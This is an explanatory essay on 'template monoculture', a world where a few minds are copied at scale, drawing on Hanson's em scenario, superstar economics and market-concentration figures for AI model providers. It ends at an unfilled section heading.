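# Template monoculture: when a few minds are copied billions of times

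## What is a template monoculture?

A template monoculture is a population of minds in which most members are copies of a few originals. "Monoculture" is a farming term for land sown with a single crop or variety. Humans don't form a template monoculture, because every brain grows separately and nobody knows how to copy one. That would change if minds could run as software. Software costs a great deal to make the first time and very little to copy, so an employer who could fill a thousand posts with copies of the best candidate would have little reason to hire the second best. In *The Age of Em*, the economist Robin Hanson (2016) worked out what such a world might look like if the software came from scanned human brains. The idea also applies to current AI, since a handful of trained models do work for hundreds of millions of people.

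### How a mind could be a file

The older proposal is brain emulation. In computing, an emulator is a program that makes a new machine behave like an old one, so that the old machine's software runs on it unchanged. Hanson used this analogy to explain his idea to the science writer John Horgan in *When Simulations Replace Reality*. Engineers would port the software of one particular brain to new hardware. They would need to know how each type of brain cell processes signals, but not why the whole arrangement thinks.

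*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) describes the steps of brain emulation. Researchers record the activity of neurons in a living brain. After the subject dies, they preserve the brain chemically, cut it into slices tens of nanometres thick and photograph the slices under an electron microscope. Software traces each cell and its connections, and people correct the tracing to produce a wiring map, or connectome. Modellers then build a network of simulated neurons with the same connections, adjust it until its activity matches the recordings, and give it a real or virtual body.

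Zanichelli and colleagues call a model an "emulation" only if it produces the right behaviour through the same internal causes as the original. A model that only matches the behaviour is a simulation. In their example, a language model trained on someone's diary would probably make something up if asked about a childhood event that the diary never mentions, whereas an emulation of the diarist would recall the event or find no memory of it.

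Nobody is close to doing this for a person. Complete connectomes exist only for small animals such as the roundworm *C. elegans* and the fruit fly. The largest human sample mapped at the level of single connections is about one cubic millimetre of cortex, less than a millionth of the brain, and people have fully checked only 104 of its roughly 16,000 neurons. Images of a whole human brain would fill 2 to 2.8 zettabytes by Zanichelli and colleagues' estimate, a zettabyte being a billion terabytes. The emulation itself would be far smaller than the pictures it came from. They allow 15 to 30 kilobytes for each mouse neuron in a running model. At that rate the 86 billion or so neurons of a human brain would take between one and three petabytes, something like a hundred large hard drives. (Human neurons may well need more.)

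It is disputed whether anyone has emulated even a fruit fly. In March 2026 the startup Eon Systems claimed a complete fruit fly emulation in a simulated body. According to The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly*, the company had published code for its brain model, which is based on a 2024 *Nature* paper by Philip Shiu and colleagues, but had not released the link between brain and body, which was the new part. In September Google and the Janelia Research Campus released a map of a male fly's central nervous system, with over 166,000 neurons and roughly 125 million connections according to Aaron Leong's *Google Mapped A Fruit Fly Brain* (2026). Within days programmers had connected it to video games. In *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* (2026), the neuroscientist Patrick Mineault wrote that "we have not uploaded flies". He explained that the map shows how many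 connections run from one neuron to another, but not how strong or slow each connection is, nor the electrical properties of the cells. Most of the demonstrations whose code he could find did not run the full loop from sensation to movement. It is also unclear how much detail an emulation needs. Modeling neurons and their connections may be enough, or it may be necessary to model single molecules.

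The other kind of file, which stores a trained AI model, already exists. An AI model of the sort behind ChatGPT is a very large network of simple calculations whose behaviour depends on billions of numbers called weights. Training adjusts the weights, using huge quantities of text and practice problems, until the network performs well, and the developer then saves them. Anyone with the saved weights and suitable computers can run the model, and can run it on a second set of computers by copying the file. The file doesn't come from a brain scan, and it isn't a copy of any particular person. In Zanichelli and colleagues' terms, a language model at most simulates the people whose writing it learned from.

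### Template, copy and clan

A *template* is a stored mind, either a brain scan turned into a working model or a set of trained weights. A *copy* is one running mind started from a template. Deleting a copy loses whatever it has learned since it started, while a flaw in the template appears in all its copies.

Hanson calls all the copies descended from one original human a *clan*. A clan can have many templates. Suppose one copy of a scanned woman trains as a lawyer and another as an engineer, and their employers save both as starting points for further copies. The resulting lawyers and engineers share a childhood and a temperament. Counting templates can therefore overstate how many different minds a population contains, while counting clans can understate its range of skills. A rough equivalent in AI is a family of models that developers tune for different purposes from one base model.

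An exact copy starts with everything the template had. In Hanson's account, a new emulation, or "em", wakes with exactly the same memories and mental habits as the one it came from. It also has the same skills, which is why copying is economically interesting. Hanson told Gizmodo that one could train a single em to be a good lawyer and then make a billion good lawyers. Temperament is copied too, including any patience, vanity or weakness for flattery. The copies then begin to differ as each gets its own clients and colleagues and makes its own mistakes, and how much they differ depends partly on how long they run.

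Template monoculture is a matter of degree. A population is less of a monoculture if most of its minds are copied from a thousand templates than if most are copied from three. There is no agreed threshold for calling a population a monoculture.

### Hanson's scenario

Hanson assumed that emulations become cheap and used standard economics and social science to work out what would follow, usually supposing competitive markets and little regulation. He did not try to show that emulations will arrive. He told Horgan that the necessary computers, scanners and cell models would probably exist within about a century, and that any scenario with at least a one percent chance deserves a book. The details below therefore depend on his assumptions, and several would not hold if copying were strongly regulated.

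In the scenario, ems displace humans in most jobs. Humans retire on their investment returns, while ems crowd into a few dense cities and mostly live and work in virtual reality. Hanson expects that once about a thousand scanned people compete for work, with about a thousand useful adjustments to their minds available, almost all wages will fall to within roughly a factor of four of the cost of renting an em's hardware and utilities. Whole teams are copied together. Most ems at any moment are "spurs", Hanson's name for copies made for a short task and then deleted or retired. The economy doubles every few weeks, and the era may last only a year or two, though it feels far longer to most ems because they run much faster than humans.

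This world has many billions of ems, perhaps trillions, and most are copies of the thousand or so humans best suited to the work. Everybody knows the leading clans by a single name, such as "John". A thousand is a round number, and Hanson has also said a few hundred, both to Horgan and in an earlier post on his blog, Overcoming Bias. In the post, those few hundred clans supply most of "trillions or far more" ems, with probably none holding more than a third of the total. Reason's review of the book, *Artificial Robot Brains Take Over the World*, puts possibly billions or even trillions of ems in each clan. A trillion ems spread over a thousand clans would average a billion apiece, though Hanson expects the clans to be very unequal. These figures don't deserve much trust as forecasts, but they agree on the scale of the change, from some eight billion separately grown brains to a thousand originals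 or fewer.

Hanson's ems are about as elite as billionaires, heads of state and Olympic champions. A critic at Econlib (2016) asked why employers would not prefer the most "robot-like" humans, humble workaholics who have hardly any personal life and serve without complaint, and concluded that most of Hanson's detail would then be backwards. This is a good objection to the detail, but a thousand docile originals would still make a monoculture, and arguably a narrower one than a thousand champions would, since selection would favour a single temperament. The Reason reviewer doubted that copies would accept deletion when their task ended, since each would be a full human mind with its own identity. Hanson regards deleting a copy made a few hours ago as a rather small loss. If the reviewer is right, the short-lived copies that do most of the work in the scenario become much harder to manage,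 or employers select hard for people who do not mind being deleted.

### How far AI systems fit

Hanson guessed that other kinds of AI would be less than halfway to human abilities when emulations arrived. But language models already do a good deal of office work and programming, while it isn't clear that anyone has emulated even a fly's brain. So the closest thing to a clan we can observe today is a widely used AI model.

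The likeness is close in that a developer trains a set of weights once and then runs it on many machines for many people at once. OpenAI reported over 400 million weekly ChatGPT users in February 2025, and a small number of models served them all. Two people who talk to the same model get the same knowledge, habits of phrasing and blind spots, apart from whatever instructions and stored notes the product adds.

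The fit is poor in other respects. Nobody has shown that these systems are minds with interests, meaning that things can go well or badly for them. Each session is also brief. It takes in text, produces text, and ends, usually without changing the weights, whereas Hanson's ems have careers and friendships, and retire when they are older.

A commenter on the Overcoming Bias post foresaw something closer to current practice. In this view, a clan would be a piece of software, started whenever a larger computation needed it and wiped from memory afterwards, because nobody would pay to keep an idle process running. Asking how many ems exist would then make no sense. That makes it hard to say what share of all minds one template supplies, so for AI it may be better to measure shares of work done or text produced. Short sessions don't make the copies less alike, because copies that stop after an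 hour have had only an hour to become different.

### When digital minds might exist

Whether any of this will concern minds in the full sense is partly a question about consciousness. *Futures with Digital Minds* (Caviola and Saad, 2025) provides the most direct evidence on expert opinion. It surveyed 67 people in February and March 2025: 18 researchers on digital minds, 18 specialists in AI research and policy, 7 professional forecasters, 20 philosophers, cognitive scientists and other academics, and 4 people who claimed no specific expertise. The survey defined a digital mind as any computer system capable of subjective experience, and asked participants to consider only systems that can be benefited or harmed at least roughly as much as a typical human.

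The median respondent thought it 90% likely that digital minds are possible in principle and 73% likely that somebody will eventually create one. The median estimate of the chance that one would exist by 2025 was 4.5%. It rose to 20% for 2030 and 40% for 2040, reached 50% for 2050, and was still only 65% for 2100. Most participants thought that brain simulations were the most likely kind of system to support experience in principle, but that the first digital mind would probably be a machine-learning system.

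Caviola and Saad warn that their sample probably overrepresents people who find digital minds plausible or important, and the differences between groups give some support for this. The median estimated chance of digital minds by 2040 was about 50% among both the digital-minds researchers and the AI specialists, 35% among the philosophers and other academics, and 15% among the forecasters, of whom there were only seven. However, a larger survey of AI researchers, which Caviola also worked on, gave the same year, 2050, for a 50% chance. All of these estimates are opinions, since no experiment has settled the question.

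In their survey, Caviola and Saad asked participants to suppose that the first digital mind is a machine-learning system created by 2040, and then to estimate how soon digital minds would together match the welfare capacity of a given number of humans. The median answers were one year for a thousand humans, five years for a billion and ten years for a trillion. A minority expected much slower growth, in some cases over centuries. One digital mind might have more welfare capacity than one person, so these figures are not counts of digital minds. Participants who expected fast growth argued that digital minds would be easy to copy, and that whoever could build one would probably already own enough computers to run many. Nobody could train a billion separate minds from scratch in five years, so a population that grew this fast would consist mostly of copies.

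### Four separate worries

The simplest worry is that copies may fail together. They start with the same blind spots, so they may go wrong at the same time and for the same reason, and a copy checking another's work may miss what the first one missed. This worry doesn't depend on whether the copies are conscious, and it applies as much to AI models in offices now as to Hanson's lawyers.

A population of copies could be very reliable and still stagnate. New ideas and customs often come from people with different knowledge and desires, and a few originals, however able, have had only a few upbringings. But billions of extra workers might produce more ideas because there are so many of them, particularly if their experiences make them less alike.

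The worry about owners would remain even if the copies were dependable and inventive. Whoever controls a template decides who may run it and at what price, and can change every future copy by changing one file. If the template is an emulation, the wishes of the person who was scanned may also conflict with those of the company that paid for the scan.

Even if the copies work well, think of new things and have decent owners, some people would still feel that a world of ten billion near-identical lives had lost something, much as many regret the death of a language even when its last speakers were fluent in another. Others would see no loss if the lives were good. Unlike the worry about failure, this disagreement depends heavily on whether the copies have lives at all.

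## Why might markets copy only a few minds?

In "The Economics of Superstars" (1981), the economist Sherwin Rosen explained why a few performers earn so much more than others who are nearly as good. His explanation needs two conditions. Buyers must regard a lesser talent as a poor replacement for a greater one, since two tickets to a dull recital don't make up for missing a brilliant one. And one person must be able to serve a great many buyers at little extra cost. Making a recording takes a singer about the same effort whether ten thousand people hear it or ten million. Most listeners therefore go to the singer they like best, and a small difference in talent becomes a very large difference in income. Plumbing doesn't meet the second condition, because even the best plumber in town can serve only one customer at a time.

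Adler (2005) reports in *Stardom and Talent* that economists disagree about how talent relates to success in the arts. Adler's own theory, from 1985, is that people enjoy an artist more when they know the work and can discuss it with others, so they benefit from following whoever is already popular. One of several equally gifted singers can then become the star by luck. If minds could be copied, Rosen's account suggests that the most copied would be at least slightly better than the rest, while on Adler's they might only be better known.

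### Removing the limit on hours

In most jobs, unlike recorded music, one person can serve only a limited number of customers. The best tax lawyer in a city has perhaps 2,000 working hours a year. If clients want 100,000 hours of tax advice, she can supply 2% of it however good she is. Other lawyers find work because she is busy, and because her fee rises until only the clients who value her most will pay it.

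A lawyer who can be copied can always take on more work. Her employer can start fifty copies to supply all 100,000 hours of legal work, and each copy costs the same to run as a copy of anyone else. The second-best lawyer then has to offer a lower price or a different skill, and the price can't be much lower if both lawyers run on the same hardware.

The outcome differs from Rosen's in that the star may not get rich. Suppose the best lawyer does 10% more work per hour than the next best, and clients care only about the cost of getting the work done. Her employer can then charge at most 10% more per hour before the rival becomes cheaper. So one template could take nearly all the work in an occupation while each copy earned little more than it cost to run, which fits Hanson's forecast of very low wages.

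### What a 10% advantage is worth

Clients usually care about more than cost, and how much they care about other things determines how far the better template gets ahead. The elasticity of substitution, *s*, measures how readily buyers switch between workers. If the price of one worker's output falls by 1% relative to another's, buyers purchase about *s*% more of it relative to the other's.

If two templates cost the same to run per hour but one does 10% more work in that time, each unit of its work is cheaper by a factor of 1.1. Buyers then purchase 1.1 to the power *s* times as many units from it as from the other. Because each unit is cheaper, they spend only 1.1 to the power (*s* − 1) times as much on it.

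| *s* | Spent on the better template per $1 spent on the other | Better template's share |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | $0.95 | 49% |
| 2 | $1.10 | 52% |
| 10 | $2.36 | 70% |
| 50 | $107 | 99% |

The difference in talent is the same in every row. At *s* = 50 the templates are almost interchangeable, so buyers choose the cheaper one. At *s* = 0.5 buyers need both, as a restaurant needs cooks and waiters, and if the cooks get faster, slightly more of the wage bill goes to the waiters.

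Nobody has measured *s* for copied minds, since there is no market in them. It is probably very high for a narrow task with a result that anyone can check, such as a standard tax return, because the client doesn't care who filled it in. It is probably much lower for counsellors or novelists. A forecast of how many minds a market would copy therefore needs a separate estimate of *s* for each job, which matters more than how much better the best minds are.

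Popularity could widen the gap. Catovic (2026), in *The Economics of Builder Saturation in Digital Markets*, models products that cost almost nothing to reproduce and compete for a fixed amount of attention. If quality means the logarithm of productivity, the basic rule for dividing that attention is the same as the one in the table. Catovic then adds a popularity term, so that people who are choosing again lean towards whatever others already use. Set that term at half strength (an exponent of one half), leave out the people who choose nothing, and run the rule until the shares settle. The effect of a quality gap doubles, and the 70% at *s* = 10 becomes about 85%. At full strength the better product eventually takes everything. The model combines older theories and doesn't test them, but Catovic also cites figures from a market where copying is already nearly free. The top 1% of the publishers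 that earn money on Apple's American App Store take about 94% of the revenue. (One percent of publishers is still a lot of publishers.)

### Hanson's guess about clans

Hanson approached the question statistically. The sizes of cities and firms follow a power law, meaning that the number of cities or firms above a given size is inversely proportional to that size raised to a fixed exponent, called the tail power. Doubling the size halves the number of cities above it if the tail power is 1, but reduces that number by only about 30% if the tail power is 1/2, so very large cities are much more common in the second case.

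If 1,000 clans are ranked by size and the tail power is 1, the second- and third-largest clans are one-half and one-third the size of the largest. The largest clan would then hold about 13% of all ems, and the top two dozen or so would hold half. If the tail power is 1/2, the second- and third-largest clans are one-quarter and one-ninth the size of the largest, which would then hold about 61% of all ems.

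At a tail power of 1, the leader's 13% share would shrink to about 7% if there were a million clans instead of a thousand. *Future Wealth Inequity*, another of Hanson's Overcoming Bias posts, makes a similar point about wealth: at a tail power of 1, the richest person in a larger population holds a smaller fraction of the total, even as wealth overall becomes more concentrated. But at 1/2, the leader keeps about 61% however many small clans join. The leader's share therefore depends heavily on whether the tail power for clans would be near 1 or well below it.

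Hanson's evidence came from brands of food and sporting goods. According to the post on Overcoming Bias, 83% of the product categories with a statistically significant estimate had a tail power below one, and the largest share that any brand held was 75%. Hanson expected a few clans to dominate each occupation in the same way. He expected less concentration across the whole economy, because firms of all kinds together have a tail power near one. His explanation is that firms suffer when they try to cover too many categories, so he guessed that no clan would hold more than a third of all ems. Under the simple ranking rule, a leading clan with a third of all ems implies a tail power of about 0.7, between the two cases above.

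The brand figures are weaker evidence than they look. They come from *Some Empirical Regularities in Market Shares* (Kohli and Sah, 2006), which fits a more flexible formula where a brand's share is proportional to (*a* + rank) raised to the power −*b*. The tail power is 1/*b*, and a positive *a* flattens the top of the ranking. In the published results, *b* is above 1 in 44 of 48 food categories, which seems to support Hanson even more strongly than his 83% did, but in 17 of the 48 Kohli and Sah simply set *b* to 10 because larger values barely improved the fit. They note that an exponential curve describes such categories about as well. The flattening also lowers the leading brand's share. One category with 17 brands has a *b* of 2, equivalent to a tail power of 1/2, but because its *a* is 3.66, the formula gives the leading brand about 24%, far below 61%.

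Groceries may also be a poor guide to labour. *Category–level drivers of the market share–rank power law relationship*, which covers 790 categories of packaged goods, found more unequal shares where prices are high and more equal ones where shops run many promotions or customers buy in volume. There is therefore no single number to apply to labour. Gabaix (2009), in *Power Laws in Economics and Finance*, lists both random growth and the economics of superstars among the mechanisms that can produce a power law, so a very large clan might be large mostly because of luck. In *The Age of Em*, Hanson expects the top clans to gain ground slowly, partly through random drift in how much capital each clan has and partly as employers learn which clans are best at which jobs.

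Another reason to doubt the limit of one third is that it depends on clans being bad at covering many occupations, as firms are bad at covering many products. Hanson wrote that some new management trick might remove the limit on firms and let them merge into a few, and copying the managers might be that trick.

### Copying whole teams

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel makes this case in *What fully automated firms will look like*, an essay he developed with Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu. He is writing about future descendants of language models, not emulations, and gives the essay only a 25% chance of being roughly right.

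Patel points out that Google can't hire a million engineers as good as Jeff Dean, one of its most celebrated programmers, but could run a million copies of an AI that good. More copies also make more training worthwhile. A course that costs $10 million and makes each copy worth $1,000 more per year would pay for itself in a year with 10,000 copies, but would take a thousand years with ten. It can therefore be worth training an already popular template to be more expert than its rivals, even if it began no better than they did. This effect adds to the concentration that Rosen's theory predicts even without it.

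Patel extends the argument to groups. He argues that some small teams, such as the early staff of SpaceX and PayPal, work far better than their members' individual records would suggest. A human company can't reproduce such a team, but a company of AIs could copy all its members, along with their habits of working together, and put the copies on a thousand projects. He expects companies to copy whichever combination has proved most effective.

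Managers might be the most valuable people to copy. A chief executive now learns what is happening in a large company through reports and meetings. In Patel's example, copies of Google's chief executive replace all 30,000 of its middle managers, review every piece of code and handle every negotiation. The copies would all want the same thing, so Google would lose less to staff who pursue their own aims. Patel also expects a central model to absorb what its copies learn.

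For the claim about whole firms, Patel borrows a question from the essayist Gwern Branwen, who asked why excellent companies don't clone themselves until they own every market. Branwen answers that companies consist of people, who are hard to copy, and that company cultures decay. AI companies wouldn't have the problem of copying people. Even so, Patel doesn't think one company must take over the economy. A firm that plans everything internally still needs profits and losses to judge whether its plans are good, and a firm that grows too large risks losing touch with its market.

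The effect of copying whole teams on variety depends on which minds are in them. A team built from eight different originals contains eight different minds even if companies copy it a million times, so copying it keeps at least eight templates in use. But Patel expects many workers to be "distilled" models, smaller systems that developers train to imitate a larger one and then specialise. The eight members of a distilled team could all come from the same original.

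### Which minds would be chosen

Who got copied would depend on willingness as well as ability. Hanson (1994) argued in *If Uploads Come First* that cheap replication of ems, which he then called "uploads", would make Darwinian evolution of values a strong force again, and that most uploads would come to value life even when it was hard or short. Consider two scanned people who are equally good at the same job. One agrees to make a copy whenever the copy could cover its costs, and the other agrees only if the copy would live in comfort. Once wages fall close to the cost of hardware, the first may have millions of copies and the second only a few. The population would change in this way even if no employer cared about attitudes. The ems in *The Age of Em* are accordingly workaholics as well as very able.

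*Superintelligence 18*, part of a reading guide to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, also mentions probable selection for minds that like work. It adds that artificial minds may outsource much of their thinking and so become less distinct from each other. The population would then become less varied even if the number of originals stayed the same. For example, copies of two different people would behave alike in many ways if they handed most of their reasoning to the same software.

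The economist Bryan Caplan proposed that employers would copy docile, "robot-like" people. His argument depends on who makes the decision, and in a follow-up at Econlib (2016) he wrote that humans would at first control both which brains they copied and the circumstances in which the copies woke. He expects that most people wouldn't regard ems as human, so the law wouldn't either, and owners could do as they liked, including keep slaves. Hanson thinks employers would rarely find pain a useful motivator, since modern firms hardly use it. Caplan answered in the original Econlib post that modern workers can quit, but Stalin's nuclear scientists couldn't, and fear of execution motivated them well enough.

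Hanson replied in the comments that control isn't always easy, and pointed to how little control shareholders have over public companies. He told another commenter, who wanted to switch each em off after its task, that in many jobs workers learn useful things about customers, tools and suppliers. The second reply is a good reason to keep experienced copies running, but it is a weak objection to choosing obedient ones to begin with.

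Caplan is probably right about temperament if owners make the choice and ability doesn't suffer. It may not suffer much, because the pool is so large. If one person in a million is good enough at a job, there are about 8,000 such people in the world. If one person in ten is humble and uncomplaining, and this is unrelated to ability, about 800 of the 8,000 are too, which is close to Hanson's thousand. An employer wouldn't have to give up much talent to get docility, provided that enough of the 800 agreed to a scan. In some jobs, though, docility may make people worse at the work. A negotiator or research director who never objects to anything is bad at the job. Employers might therefore use stubborn copies for a few jobs and compliant ones for nearly all the rest.

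### What works against concentration

Chiu, Zhang and van der Schaar (2026), in *When AI Agents Compete for Jobs*, tested the effect of specialisation in a simulated marketplace. AI agents bid for jobs, and the market ranked the bids by price and by the agent's reputation for that type of job. In one experiment, run 20 times, 100 agents acted at random. When agents could take on many jobs at once, those with the best reputations won a disproportionate share, and if there was only one type of job, a single agent could dominate the market. Work was spread more evenly when there were more types of job, and the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that runs from 0 (everyone has the same) to nearly 1 (one member has everything), fell from 0.70 with one type to 0.24 with 64.

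Another of their experiments limited how much work each agent could take on, much as limited hours would. Eight language models and two simple fixed strategies competed for 16 jobs per round, and no agent could hold more than three, or just under 19%. The most successful agent took 15% of the jobs, mostly by bidding low. Its winning bids averaged about 55% of the posted budget. The only rival with a slightly better average reputation charged more and took 11%. A cheap template might beat a slightly more talented one in the same way.

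Specialisation is less of a safeguard than the fall in the Gini coefficient suggests. It stops one *agent* from doing everything, but the 64 specialists could all be copies of one able person, sent to different training courses. Specialisation therefore raises the number of templates in use without necessarily raising the number of clans. The same is true of complementary skills that one person could have learned. A surgeon and an anaesthetist need different training but not obviously different originals. The case for several originals is stronger where jobs need different temperaments, such as those of someone who generates ideas and someone who enjoys finding fault with them. According to Reason, Hanson thinks that at most a thousand originals would supply all the variation in values and productivity that the em economy needs.

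Buyers may also want variety for its own sake. The economists Avinash Dixit and Joseph Stiglitz built a standard model of this, using the same *s* as the table above. In their model, a buyer who spreads a fixed amount of spending over ten equally good templates instead of one gets 10^(1/(*s* − 1)) times as much value. At *s* = 10 that is 29% more, which beats a single template that is 10% better. At *s* = 50 it is only 5% more, so the buyer should choose the better template. Catovic notes that markets in models of this kind can supply too much variety or too little. Buyers might instead prefer less variety. Hanson suggested that people would prefer to deal with a few hundred types they had come to know over a lifetime, much as foragers dealt mostly with people they already knew.

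When a company relies on one template, its staff learn that template's habits and build their procedures around it. Leaving gets harder every year, so the supplier can raise the price. Keeping a second supplier insures against this. If the other template's work costs 10% more per unit, giving it a fifth of the work raises the total bill by 2%. That is worth paying if it prevents at least a one-in-five chance of a 10% price rise. But people often underrate lock-in until it has happened, and by then the cost of switching protects the market leader.

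Regulation could stop the process directly, by limiting how many copies anyone may run. Hanson mostly assumed that it wouldn't. Caplan, who expects the em economy to grow far more slowly than Hanson does, pointed out that even the most favourable governments create plenty of obstacles, especially to technologies that threaten whoever holds power. He also anticipated the reply that ems would start in the most permissive country.

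Other rules might concentrate the market further. Suppose a government required a safety licence for every template and the tests cost $50 million. The tests would cost $50 per copy for a template with a million copies and $500,000 per copy for a template with a hundred.

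## Is the market for AI models settling on a few?

Nobody can hire a copy of a lawyer yet, but companies already buy work from copies of trained AI models. That market is the nearest available test of whether copying drives buyers towards a few originals. So far, a few companies supply most of the AI that businesses pay for, though how dominant they look depends on the measure. These companies replace their models several times a year.

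### Why the market might tip

Korinek and Vipra (2024), in *Concentrating Intelligence*, split the cost of a large AI model into three parts. The developer pays once to train the general model. They quote an estimate of $130 million for the computing behind Google's Gemini Ultra in 2023. Somebody then pays a smaller sum to adapt the model to each kind of job, such as answering patients' questions. Finally, every answer costs a little to produce. In November 2024 OpenAI charged $1 for 100,000 tokens of text from its GPT-4o model, probably close to its own cost. (A token is a short piece of text, often a syllable or a short word.)

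Suppose a model costs $130 million to train and each 1,000-token answer costs one cent to produce. A developer that sells a billion answers must charge about 14 cents per answer to break even, while one that sells a trillion can charge barely more than one cent. The larger developer can therefore undercut the smaller one without having a better model, whereas Rosen's superstars needed at least a slight edge in talent.

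The same model can also correct prose, plan a holiday, check computer code and give health advice, so its developer can spread the cost of training over many industries. Economists call this an economy of scope. It weakens the case for Hanson's guess that no clan would hold more than a third of all ems.

Korinek and Vipra also cite an estimate that spending on computing to train the most advanced systems roughly tripled every year. If customers' spending only doubles each year, the number of developers the market can support falls by a third a year. They could not say whether training costs or customers' spending would grow faster, and later figures don't settle it. Tully, Redfern and colleagues (2025) at the venture capital firm Menlo Ventures estimate in *2025: The State of Generative AI in the Enterprise* that company spending on generative AI grew 3.2-fold in 2025, but the part that includes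 access to models only doubled.

Korinek and Vipra worry that the market could "tip", as several markets for online platforms did. Many firms entered those markets and lost money for years, until one or a few survivors began to earn monopoly profits. Some of the forces behind this are weaker for AI models. For instance, people gain little when others join ChatGPT, whereas a social network is useless without other members. But users still tend to stay with what they know. A developer with better models can also use them to write code and so build the next model sooner, an advantage that platforms lacked. If progress doesn't become too much harder, the leader could pull further ahead.

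In November 2024 the market for AI models showed little sign of settling on a few. A year earlier GPT-4 had been well ahead of every other model, but by then 16 laboratories had passed the original GPT-4 on a leaderboard where people choose between two models' answers. People would have preferred OpenAI's best model to Google's only about 55% of the time. Elon Musk founded xAI in March 2023, and it reached third place within 17 months. OpenAI had cut the cost of a given amount of output by 92% in under 20 months. Korinek and Vipra thought this was close to Bertrand competition, in which sellers of near-identical goods undercut each other until the price barely covers the cost of one more unit.

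A developer can't cover the cost of training with prices that low. The price war is good evidence that nobody had a monopoly in 2024, but weak evidence about where the market will end up, because the platform markets also had years of losses before one or a few firms came to dominate them.

Low prices may even help a developer lock customers in. In *The Economics of AI Foundation Models*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2025) analyze the lock-in that arises as a company learns to adapt one developer's model. If the learning effect is strong enough, the developer does best by charging little at first, because an experienced customer will stay when a competitor arrives. Their analysis is theoretical, and they don't measure how strong the learning effect is.

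### Spending, tokens and users

In November 2025, Tully and colleagues surveyed 495 people who make decisions about AI at American companies. They weighted the answers by each company's scale and compared the results with published accounts. They estimate that Anthropic received 40% of company spending on language model APIs, which let one firm's software call another firm's model. OpenAI received 27% and Google 21%, so the three together received 88%. The estimate comes from Menlo, which has invested in Anthropic and so has a stake in the result.

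Those three shares alone give a Herfindahl-Hirschman index, the sum of the squared percentages, of 2,770. American competition authorities call a market highly concentrated when its index is above 1,800. For 2023, Tully and colleagues put OpenAI at 50%, Anthropic at 12% and Google at 7%, which gives about 2,690. On these figures, the market was roughly as concentrated in 2025 as two years before, but with a different leader. Shares can move quickly. Menlo Ventures' *2025 Mid-Year LLM Market Update* (2025) had Anthropic at 32%, though part of the change since then may come from surveying different people.

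The shares also don't follow Hanson's ranking rule. With a tail power of 1, a leader at 40% would have rivals at 20% and 13%. The actual rivals are larger than that, and everyone else shares 12%. A high fixed cost could produce this pattern if only a few developers can afford to compete, leaving very little of the market for smaller ones.

In *Leaders, gainers and unexpected winners in the enterprise AI arms race*, another venture capital firm, a16z, puts OpenAI's share of company spending at about 56%, twice Menlo's figure. Some of the difference may come from office subscriptions such as ChatGPT Enterprise, which Menlo counts separately from API access. The size of the market is also uncertain. According to *Reconciling Enterprise AI Revenue*, the largest of four widely cited figures for companies' AI spending in 2025 is 40 times the smallest.

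Concentration looks much lower on OpenRouter, a platform that gives customers access to models from many developers. Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, calculated a concentration index of 1,149 from the shares on 20 July 2026, about what nine equal suppliers would give. The largest supplier had 19%. But a company that wants only OpenAI's models can buy from OpenAI, so the platform attracts people who like to switch. Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025), in *Economies of Open Intelligence*, rejected OpenRouter as a measure of open-model use because it has a limited set of users and favours models that are hard to buy elsewhere. The bias could be large, since Chinese developers supplied about 66% of OpenRouter's traffic in July 2026, whereas Tully and colleagues had found that Chinese open models made up 1% of companies' API use eight months earlier.

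Market shares measured in money and in tokens would differ even in the same sample. Suppose one supplier sells 100 million tokens at $10 per million and another sells 400 million at $1 per million. The expensive supplier has 20% of the tokens and 71% of the revenue. Tokens better reflect how much of the work copies of each model do, which is what matters for a template monoculture. OpenRouter's token counts are therefore the better measure, but they come from a worse sample.

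The market looks even more open when measured by counting users. Awan, Munaf and Noor (2026) surveyed 170 people for *Beyond Benchmarks* and found that 82.4% had used at least two AI assistants in the previous six months, with an average of 2.83. But the respondents were enthusiasts, recruited through Reddit and professional networks, and about four in five used an assistant nearly every day. Someone who asks ChatGPT 95 questions and Gemini five also counts as a user of both. Awan and colleagues conclude that switching costs are negligible, but people whose first assistant was ChatGPT rated it 1.34 points higher, out of five, than people who came to it from a competitor, so habit seems to matter more than that conclusion allows.

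### Suppliers and models

Several companies can sell the same template, so market shares by company can understate concentration. According to Korinek and Vipra, OpenAI had 39% of spending on generative AI at the end of 2023 and Microsoft had 30%, and both sold products that ran on OpenAI's GPT-4 series. With Google's 7% included, the concentration index is about 2,470 if OpenAI and Microsoft are counted separately and about 4,810 if they are counted as one family of models.

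Supplier shares can also overstate how concentrated use is on a single model, since one supplier may sell a large model, a small one and several older versions. Anthropic's 40% share in 2025 is an upper limit on any one of its models' shares.

It is also unclear what counts as one model among open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. Longpre and colleagues studied downloads of 851,000 models from Hugging Face, the main site for sharing them, between June 2020 and August 2025. Before late 2022, Google, Meta and OpenAI together accounted for 40% to 60% of downloads. The share going to developers outside the top 20 has since risen from about a fifth to more than half. Among models created in the year to August 2025, the most popular, DeepSeek-R1, had 2.8% of downloads. These figures don't measure use, since a downloaded file may serve a million people or sit unused, and they can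 overstate variety, since many of the files are adapted versions of the same few originals. Xu and colleagues cite a count of more than 150,000 published derivatives of Qwen, a family of models from the Chinese company Alibaba, which in Hanson's terms are many templates in one clan.

Requests are more concentrated than downloads. Li, He and colleagues (2026), in *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?*, measured traffic in the last quarter of 2025 on AI Ping, a Chinese service that passes requests to companies running open-weight models. Five of the 16 model families on their chart received 87.4% of the requests, and the largest received 32.0%. The Herfindahl-Hirschman index for these families is 2,020 out of 10,000. DeepSeek made the two largest families, which together received 57% of requests, so an index by developer would be above 3,200. These figures cover only one service's customers.

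Akimitsu also reports an index of about 490 for the developers of frontier models, but it is based on how many models each organisation released, not how much people used them. It shows that buyers had plenty of models to choose from. By country, the same index rose from about 2,980 in 2023 to about 5,540 in the first seven months of 2026, because nearly all the releases came from the United States and China. Concentration is far higher in the chip supply chain, which every developer depends on, including newcomers that can pay for training. ASML makes all the machines that print the most advanced chips, and TSMC does about 90% of the packaging that AI chips need.

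### How long a model stays ahead

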